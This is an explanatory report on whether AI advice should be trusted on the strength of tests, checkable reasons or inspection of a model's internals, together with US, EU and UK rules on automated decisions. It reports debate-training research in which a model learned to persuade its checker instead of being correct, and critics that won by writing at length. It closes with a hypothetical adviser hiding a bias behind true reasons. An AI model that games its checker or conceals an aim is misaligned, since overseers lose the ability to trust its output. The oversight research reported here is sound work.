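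In one real case, a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. London answers that the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is correct, but testing it for that decision in a trial would have meant sending some asthmatic patients home.

Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between testing and explanation. Developers can use explanations to discard implausible models early and then run trials on the rest. Since trials are slow and costly, this could save money and protect patients. The benefit is hard to estimate, because drug developers already favour candidates with a plausible mechanism and most of those still fail.

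### Decisions without a measured outcome

If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Records of who came back exist only for released defendants, who probably differ from those detained. Someone who leaves a partner never learns how staying would have turned out. Other outcomes arrive too late to be useful. A hospital can check a ten-year survival forecast only after ten years, when it will probably have replaced the model several times.

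A defender of testing can answer that a forecaster can build a track record even when each event is unique. Nobody can test a single forecast that a particular company will default, but the results of several hundred such forecasts show whether the forecaster is calibrated. This works well for predictions but much less well for advice on questions like whether to leave a partner, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be and so have no shared standard for scoring the advice.

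### Whether this case is an exception

A trial shows how an AI adviser performs on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that a doctor who knows the grounds for prescribing lithium can withhold it from a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. With a black box, the doctor does not know which facts mattered. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare the patient with the people in the training data. That works only for traits that the developer recorded and published.

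Calibrated confidence should help here, since an adviser should be less sure about unusual cases. But calibration tends to get worse when cases differ from the training data, according to the literature summary in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026). *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including the since-superseded GPT-5, on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, with 81 per cent confidence and 83 per cent accuracy. When each correct option was replaced with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option only 19 per cent of the time, yet its average confidence fell only to 69 per cent. The test is a little unfair, because the facts of each case were as complete as before and only the list of answers was wrong. Still, a doctor who had learned to trust the model's confidence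 on ordinary questions would have had little warning that most of its answers were now wrong.

### Where the view is strongest and weakest

Relying on tests is most justified when an AI adviser answers the same narrow question thousands of times and the correct answer soon becomes known regardless of the advice. Retinal screening comes close to this. The photographs are similar, a specialist can examine a sample of patients to confirm the results, and a large programme screens enough people to check accuracy for each group separately. Explanations are also least useful there, because doctors learn little from a heat map.

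Lending and pre-trial release are harder cases for this view. Both involve many decisions, but lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and courts can't observe how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released. Many people also think defendants are owed reasons, however accurate the tool is. The view is weakest for private dilemmas and for rare public decisions, such as whether to evacuate a town, because there are few comparable cases to learn from and people may still disagree afterwards about whether the advice was good.

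## The view that advice must come with reasons people can check

People who want advice to come with reasons, and not just good test results, argue for this on two grounds. The practical one is that a doctor who can check the reasons may catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. The moral one is that whoever refuses someone a loan or detains them before trial owes that person an explanation, even if the decision is correct. Reasons that serve one of these purposes may not serve the other. For example, a list of drug interactions might help a doctor a great deal but mean nothing to the patient.

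### Checking an answer instead of working it out

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the recommendation with less effort than working out the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an adviser reports only that there is a way through, the person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the adviser draws its route, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is quicker than finding a route, which may mean trying every turning. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take impractically long but checking a proposed one is fast.

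How much people can verify from an explanation depends on the question. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. A route to one of three exits does little to show which exit is nearest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three. A highlighted sentence in a trusted reference work is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the critic may later call the film terrible.

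Even a poor adviser is useful if people can check its answers. Suppose it is right with probability *q*, the person alone is right with probability *h*, and she always recognises a correct recommendation. She accepts the correct ones and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, an adviser that is right only 10 per cent of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80 per cent to 82 per cent. An adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 96 per cent. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that her checks never fail and that she does as well as usual on the cases the adviser gets wrong, which are probably the hard ones.

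Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed the same benefit, and in those three tasks, people did equally well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when they already knew the results.

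If they are right, faithfulness matters less than Rudin supposes, at least for a single decision, because a doctor can still use an unfaithful explanation to confirm the answer. Developers still need faithful explanations to find faults like the asthma rule.

The theory also implies that explanations can do little to help people with forecasts. An explanation can let a judge check the facts behind a forecast, such as whether a defendant has missed court before, but not whether he will miss his next date. Fok and Weld add that it makes little sense to judge reliance on forecasts by their outcomes. If two borrowers have identical files and only one defaults, the same advice was right once and wrong once, and the loan officer could not have told the cases apart. They would call her reliance appropriate if she follows the adviser whenever she can expect it to do better than she would.

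### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking takes less effort. They asked 731 people, recruited online, to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Whenever it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

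| Comparison | Participants | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route against no explanation | 340 | Lower on the largest mazes (50 × 50), no clear difference on smaller ones |
| Highlighted route against written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340 | Lower with the highlighted route on medium and large mazes |
| Route that turns blue after crossing a wall, against four other displays | 286 | Zero with the blue route, which 15 people saw |
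| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze against 1 cent | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

Some people count towards more than one comparison. In a fifth experiment, 76 people chose between harder work for more pay and easier work for less. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to get a highlighted route than to get written directions.

In the second experiment, the written directions described the same kind of route as the highlighted line, but they didn't reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. An adviser can therefore give complete and accurate reasons that people still don't check, because matching the words to the maze is too much work. The results also suggest that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, since a few more cents made people more careful.

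The experiments favored explanations in one respect, because every wrong suggestion had a flaw that anyone could find by tracing the route carefully. A medical adviser, however, can recommend the wrong drug for reasons that all look sound. The experiments also had very low stakes, whereas a doctor has more to lose from a mistake but less time per case.

### Documents one click away

To check a written claim, people usually have to read its sources, and they seldom do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on an AI's links. In the paper's own experiment, each of 208 people saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system rated each claim true or false, gave its certainty and offered two documents that people could open in the same window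 with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead. People had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

This time, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions and the explanation in 52 per cent. Among those given no real explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups that had one. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the documents, which saves time if the explanation is accurate but could mislead them if its quotations are selective.

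With the evidence a click away, people used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and still used it 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much access to them reduced overreliance.

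People also need to be able to check the evidence itself. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. The people who trusted the system most used the evidence least, although they were the most likely to need to check the advice.

### Help that verifies nothing

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) rejects the claim that an explanation must verify the answer to be useful. It values an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Information that gives no evidence about the right answer can still improve decisions by showing people when to rely on themselves. Suppose an AI system that advises on skin cancer includes a note that its training data contained few patients with dark skin. The note doesn't show whether a mole is malignant, but it gives a doctor treating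 a patient with dark skin good reason to trust her own examination or order a biopsy.

Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a flaw, as when a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung, but they think explanations rarely help. AI advisers are often wrong for plausible reasons, which don't make the doctor suspicious. They are also sometimes right for bad reasons, in which case the doctor may reject a correct answer, or at best has to start the diagnosis again.

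Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although people can't verify that a review is fake from highlighted words. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

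The objection refutes the strong claim that only verification helps. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a checkable reason shows the doctor what is wrong, while a warning about reliability only alerts her to be careful. If she has only the warning, she still needs to be able to solve the problem herself.

### When the adviser knows more than the person

People can check an adviser's reasoning only if they can judge its steps. If an AI adviser knows far more chemistry than its user, she may be unable to judge any of them. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. For example, a patient who can't follow the pharmacology might still see which side is right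 when one points to a line on the drug's label that contradicts the other.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a limited judge could certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, given enough rounds of debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions, like a path through a maze, one party can simply show. But this result assumes that the judge carries out each check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for conversations with a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and anyone using them has to supply both rates for each application.

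Debate has a modest record with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Judges who read a debate went from 41 to 58 per cent correct. Another group questioned a single adviser, which argued for the false claim half the time, and went from 51 to 49 per cent correct.

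Fifty-eight per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, so the single adviser was easy to beat. Pooling several people's judgements, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. AI judges improved less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

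According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the favourable results on debate come from experiments in which the judge could not see the reference material. In those experiments, debate may help simply because the debaters quote that material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this advantage by showing weaker AI judges the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. One model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed. In three of five pairs of models, judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they heard the critic as well as the proposer. The improvement was 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing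 measurable.

In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to take the critic's word instead of checking it. The same could easily happen in a hospital. A second AI opinion helps a doctor if it points to something she can look up, but otherwise she has no way to choose between two confident advisers.

Another approach is to train the adviser to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Elasky and colleagues describe how Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models over repeated rounds of an adversarial game until a small model could evaluate their solutions. This training aims to make reasoning readable. Readable reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion, but a reader should find the error more easily.

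Rewarding a model whenever a weaker checker accepts its work can backfire. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's older Gemini 2.5 family on maths problems this way. As training went on, the checker approved more of the model's solutions but fewer of them were correct, because the model had learned to persuade the checker. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue that the solutions were wrong, the checker's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the latter two.

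The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the checker favoured length. The researchers think that without such limits, debate training probably leads models to fool the judge. Likewise, if a developer trains an adviser on users' approval, the adviser's reasons may become more convincing over time without becoming easier to check.

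### Reasons owed to the people affected

The moral argument for requiring reasons doesn't depend on whether those reasons catch mistakes. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) contrasts this argument with the view, held in effect by London and others, that a procedure is justified if it gives the right result often enough.

Buijsman's first reply is that an accurate adviser does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who saw advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate scored 53.9 per cent, and people without it scored 55.5 per cent. Those who saw the advice kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time when they disagreed with the system. Reasons might have shown them when to accept the advice, although Buijsman concedes that most explanations tested so far have not helped. Reasons also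 make mistakes easier to correct. A mortgage applicant who accepts every fact in her file may still dispute the conclusion the bank drew from them, but she can't do that if nobody knows how the bank reached it.

The procedural arguments, which Buijsman draws from several philosophers, would apply even if the outcomes were identical. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, both by planning how to meet the rules and by holding someone to account afterwards. Vaassen argues that unexplained decisions take away people's ability to shape their own lives. Lazar argues on democratic grounds that those who hold power over others must be able to show that they use it legitimately, even when they use it for good ends.

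A bank could meet some of these demands by publishing what its system is for, how accurate it is and whom it tends to misjudge. Buijsman thinks this lets people object to the system as a whole, but the applicant also wants to know why the bank refused her, and she can't learn that from average error rates.

London would point out that people explain their own decisions badly. A judge may rule on a hunch and write tidy reasons for it afterwards. Buijsman replies that others can still assess those reasons. An appeal court can see that they fail to support the ruling without knowing what the judge was thinking. This brings the moral argument closer to Fok and Weld's position, because reasons that nobody can check give the person affected very little to argue with.

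### More trust in an unfavourable ruling

People seem to want reasons they can check. A November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

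On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court had shown them respect. Even with an explanation, average trust was only just above the midpoint, and people on average still leaned towards appealing.

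None of this shows that the rulings were justified. The participants imagined them, so there was no correct ruling to compare them with. Everyone benefits when an explanation helps people accept sound rulings, but if it also leads them to accept unsound ones, it removes a safeguard, because courts find their mistakes through appeals. A better experiment would give some participants a flawed ruling and test whether the explanation made them more likely to appeal. Explaining how the AI worked in general reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as explaining its recommendation, although the general explanation presumably gave people much less to contest.

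Some legal philosophers whom Buijsman cites hold that a fair procedure must let people be heard and that their sense of its fairness matters in itself. On that view, a court that explains its decisions treats people better than one that doesn't, even if both decide every case the same way. But a court could make people feel respected without giving them a real chance to object.

### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

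Buijsman does not conclude that courts and hospitals must give up black boxes. What people are owed is an explanation of the decision, and a person can sometimes give one in full although an opaque system helped. It depends on the system's role. If a tool recommends detention and the judge orders detention, the judge can hardly explain the order without explaining the tool. Buijsman prefers roles in which the output is further from the final decision, and gives three examples:

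- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. The doctor then diagnoses the patient from test results she understands.
- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and if either saw a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The hospital's diagnosis rested on those tests.
- A health insurer's system pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees assess all the others without AI advice, so a person can explain every refusal.

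This is an attractive compromise because it requires only what current systems can deliver. It also removes the temptation to just agree with the machine. Buijsman accepts that the practical objection would not apply to an opaque system in a more direct role if it improved results, but the procedural objection would remain.

However, the compromise still lets the opaque system influence the result in each example, at a point that the explanation leaves out. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor may give a full and honest account of a wrong diagnosis. A patient could challenge the doctor's reading of the results, but would have no reason to ask about a test that nobody ordered. Similarly, an insurance customer whose claim goes to an employee can dispute the employee's reasons for refusing it, but she can't find out why the system didn't pay her, as it paid her neighbour.

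## What laws and regulators require of AI advice

American, EU and British law is closest to the view that advice must come with reasons people can check. None of the rules below requires a readable model or an examination of a model's internal computations. They mostly treat test results as information to disclose, although in US medicine test results can also replace reasons. The American rule is meant to inform the doctor, while many of the European and British rules inform the person affected by the decision.

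### United States: reviewing the basis of medical advice

Under US law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
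3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January and corrected a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can meet the fourth condition in another way. The table shows the FDA's recommendations, with the agency's example of software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease.

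| What to show the doctor | Kidney disease example |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Treatment options for these patients, when the decision is not urgent |
| Inputs, and the quality they need | Diagnosis, lab results and demographics from the patient's record |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation | The practice guidelines that the software applies, and the studies behind them |
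| What is known and unknown about this patient | How the patient matches the guidelines' criteria, and which expected data are missing |

The first three rows describe the system as a whole, and the last concerns the individual recommendation. The FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also asks developers to put the most useful details first, to avoid overloading the doctor.

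Software can have a long label and still fail the fourth condition. One of the FDA's examples is software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The label gives its purpose, users and outputs, but the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program, which ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

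Software that fails the fourth condition can still be sold, but it loses the exemption and is regulated as a device, which means regulators assess whether it is safe and effective. US law therefore treats reasons and test results partly as substitutes. A black box that London would accept because of good trial results can still reach hospitals, but it has to go through the stricter device process.

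### Urgent decisions and single answers

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a doctor who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, no matter how clear its explanations are. The FDA's reasoning fits Fok and Weld's argument about the effort of checking. But Covington, a law firm that analysed the 6 January version, points out that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

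In the third condition, the FDA reads "recommendations" as options for the doctor to consider, so a ranked list of drugs qualifies but a single directive does not. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list under the 2022 guidance even when only one treatment made sense. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

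For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also estimate someone's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will treat it as a device.

This is a sensible change, since padding a list with poor options doesn't make a doctor more independent. But Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. The doctor may have wanted advice on that same question.

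The FDA lists AI among the methods a developer might describe, so Covington slightly overstates the problem when it also complains that the guidance is silent on AI. But the guidance doesn't explain how a chatbot for doctors could qualify. The kidney software has a fixed purpose and known inputs, while a chatbot will take almost any question in any form, so it is hard to describe the relevant data and validation in advance. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some of it under other policies.

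### European Union: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses in areas such as employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. The second covers certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

These duties apply to an AI adviser even when a person makes the final decision. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission make a system's intended purpose the only test of whether it falls under a listed use. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and having it doesn't remove a system from that category. A provider can still claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself, but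 the Act rules out the exemption for systems that profile people.

Three articles matter most for advice:

- **Article 13** requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override the system or stop it.
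- **Article 86** gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 13 partly reflects the view that tested results matter most, since it obliges providers to disclose accuracy. It requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a black box with thorough instructions could probably comply. The article could also be read more strictly, because it is hard to interpret an output without some idea of what produced it.

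Article 86 comes closer to the moral case for giving reasons, since it gives the person affected a right to an explanation. But it applies only to some of the listed uses. A patient doesn't have this right merely because her doctor used a high-risk medical device.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as Kowalski reports. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so if the postponement covers only that chapter, Article 86 has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the chapter that defines them has been delayed, so it might not yet cover any systems.

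### Two rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. On its face, the article does not cover advice, because a person who receives advice still makes the decision.

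In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Without the Court's ruling, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

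The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a credit score for the score to count as an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The outcome is much less clear for a lender that looks at other evidence and rejects, say, two-thirds of applicants with poor scores.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Under the GDPR, people subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand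 them.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual can help her find out whether the company used a wrong fact and what she could change, though it may be too little for a decision-maker, as Rudin objects. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

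### United Kingdom: a human who is meaningfully involved

The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. They come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and have applied in full since 5 February 2026:

- **Article 22A** treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
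- **Article 22B** restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health records.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for significant automated decisions. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- **Article 22D** lets the government define "meaningful human involvement" in particular cases and add to the safeguards.

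The same Act requires less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions are not entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if no one uses it.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, bases "meaningful" human involvement on whether a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, considers the relevant facts, and has the authority to change the result. Designing the system, entering the data or making occasional spot checks doesn't count. The person should also be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks".

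Taken literally, that last test would require interpretability, because nobody can teach an official the logic of a system that nobody understands. The ICO probably means something weaker, such as knowing what the system measures and where it tends to fail. Under the literal reading, organisations could still use black boxes, but they would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards, and the employee reviewing a complaint would not understand the system's logic either.

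For decisions that count as automated, the ICO's draft guidance would require more than a general privacy notice. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes a requirement that people be able to "meaningfully understand the decision" and which aspects of their case influenced it. That requirement may change. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

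### The duty to inquire

The Article 22C safeguards don't apply if a British official is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI's advice strongly influenced her. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty fills part of this gap. It comes from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*.

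A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, and therefore had to select pupils before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council could not manage the selection in time and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked two questions:

1. Had the minister asked himself the right question? He had to decide whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was a good one.
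2. Had he taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that when AI advice materially influences a decision, reasonable steps include inquiring into the AI system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. How much an official must find out depends on the law she is applying and how heavily she relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were.

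The duty to investigate is limited. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. A later immigration case strengthens the duty slightly, because the Court of Appeal held that having the right information matters more when an official has wide discretion.

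Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review when important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because if an authority relies heavily on an AI system, information about the system's reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational. This argument for how courts should extend the duty is plausible, but Huq does not report that they have done so. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, expects judicial review to fill gaps between the regulatory regimes for automated decisions, which suggests that judges may be open to extending the duty.

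### A benefits officer and a risk score

Suppose a public office helps people with their rent. Software scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains false information, based partly on the claimant's address history and health records. An officer can pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or ask for more documents. She has seven minutes per claim and no information about how the software performed in tests. She refuses 97% of claims that score above 80. Ana's claim scores 84, and the officer refuses it.

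In the EU, Ana could cite SCHUFA to argue that her score was itself the decision. But SCHUFA supplied scores to a separate company, and the Court worried that neither would have to explain the result, whereas in Ana's case one office holds all the information. A court would probably still ask whether the officer decided anything. If the officer didn't, the office needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects claimants, and using health data brings further limits. Ana can also ask about the logic behind her score. The office might tell her that the score would have been 55 if her address had matched the tenancy register, so she would know to check the register.

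Now suppose the office trains the officer, gives her half an hour per claim, and finds that she disagrees with a quarter of the high scores. The decision is probably hers, so Ana can no longer count on a right to learn how the score works. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 86 should restore part of that right, because the Act lists software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The office would have to explain what part the score played and the main elements of the refusal, even though the officer made the decision herself.

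In the UK, the hurried officer would probably fail the ICO's test because she can't judge the scores without knowing the software's limits. Her 97 refusals alone don't show that she fails it, since the scores might be right. If she does fail, Ana would be entitled to the Article 22C safeguards. Because the software uses health records, the office would also need Ana's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis backed by a substantial public interest.

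When the careful officer decides the claim, the British safeguards do not apply, and Ana has to rely on ordinary appeals or the *Tameside* duty. Lord Diplock's first question is useful here because the officer must decide whether Ana qualifies for help, and a claim can resemble past false claims without being false. On his second question, Huq's argument would require the office to find out whether the software is reliable for claims like Ana's. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that officials must not give up a discretion by reducing it to a yes-or-no decision on an algorithm's advice. If the officer's screen offers only "pay" and "refuse", the office has removed two choices that the law gave the officer.

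So, until Article 86 takes full effect, the more carefully the officer works, the fewer rights Ana has to learn about the score. This makes some sense, because a careful officer can give her own reasons. But as with the insurer's automatic payments, those reasons wouldn't show whether the score led the officer to look more closely at Ana's claim than at others.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules requires proof that an explanation is faithful. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closest, because an account of the procedure "actually applied" has to be true, but the Court set no test for checking this. A regulator could compare a scorecard with the company's account of it. If a language model writes a paragraph about why it recommended refusing a claim, the regulator can check the facts in the paragraph but may have no way to tell whether they led to the recommendation.

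The rules also don't require anyone to show that explanations improve decisions. The FDA mentions that some developers may need usability tests, but these check whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they catch more errors. Article 14 requires a design that lets people stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often people follow wrong advice. An AI adviser could satisfy every rule on explanations described here even if its explanations made people worse at catching errors, as in the earlier example of 100 cases.

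The law protects people least when they ask AI for personal advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, because no bank or public office is making a decision about them. The AI Act doesn't list relationship advice as a high-risk use either. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, but it doesn't require providers to explain the advice.

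## The view that a language model must be examined from inside

A language model can write convincing reasons for almost any recommendation. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who read a model's arguments for both sides picked the right answer only 58 per cent of the time. If a model can defend either answer that well, the reasons it gives for its own advice are weak evidence of what produced the advice. Some researchers therefore want experts to examine a model's internal computations before people rely on it.

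The worry is greatest when an adviser has an aim that its users don't know about. Suppose two blood-pressure drugs suit most patients equally well, and an adviser favours the more expensive one because of something in its training. For each patient it can offer a true and relevant reason, such as a simpler dose. A doctor who checks the reason, as Fok and Weld recommend, will find it true. The bias shows only in the hospital's drug bill, because each prescription is defensible.

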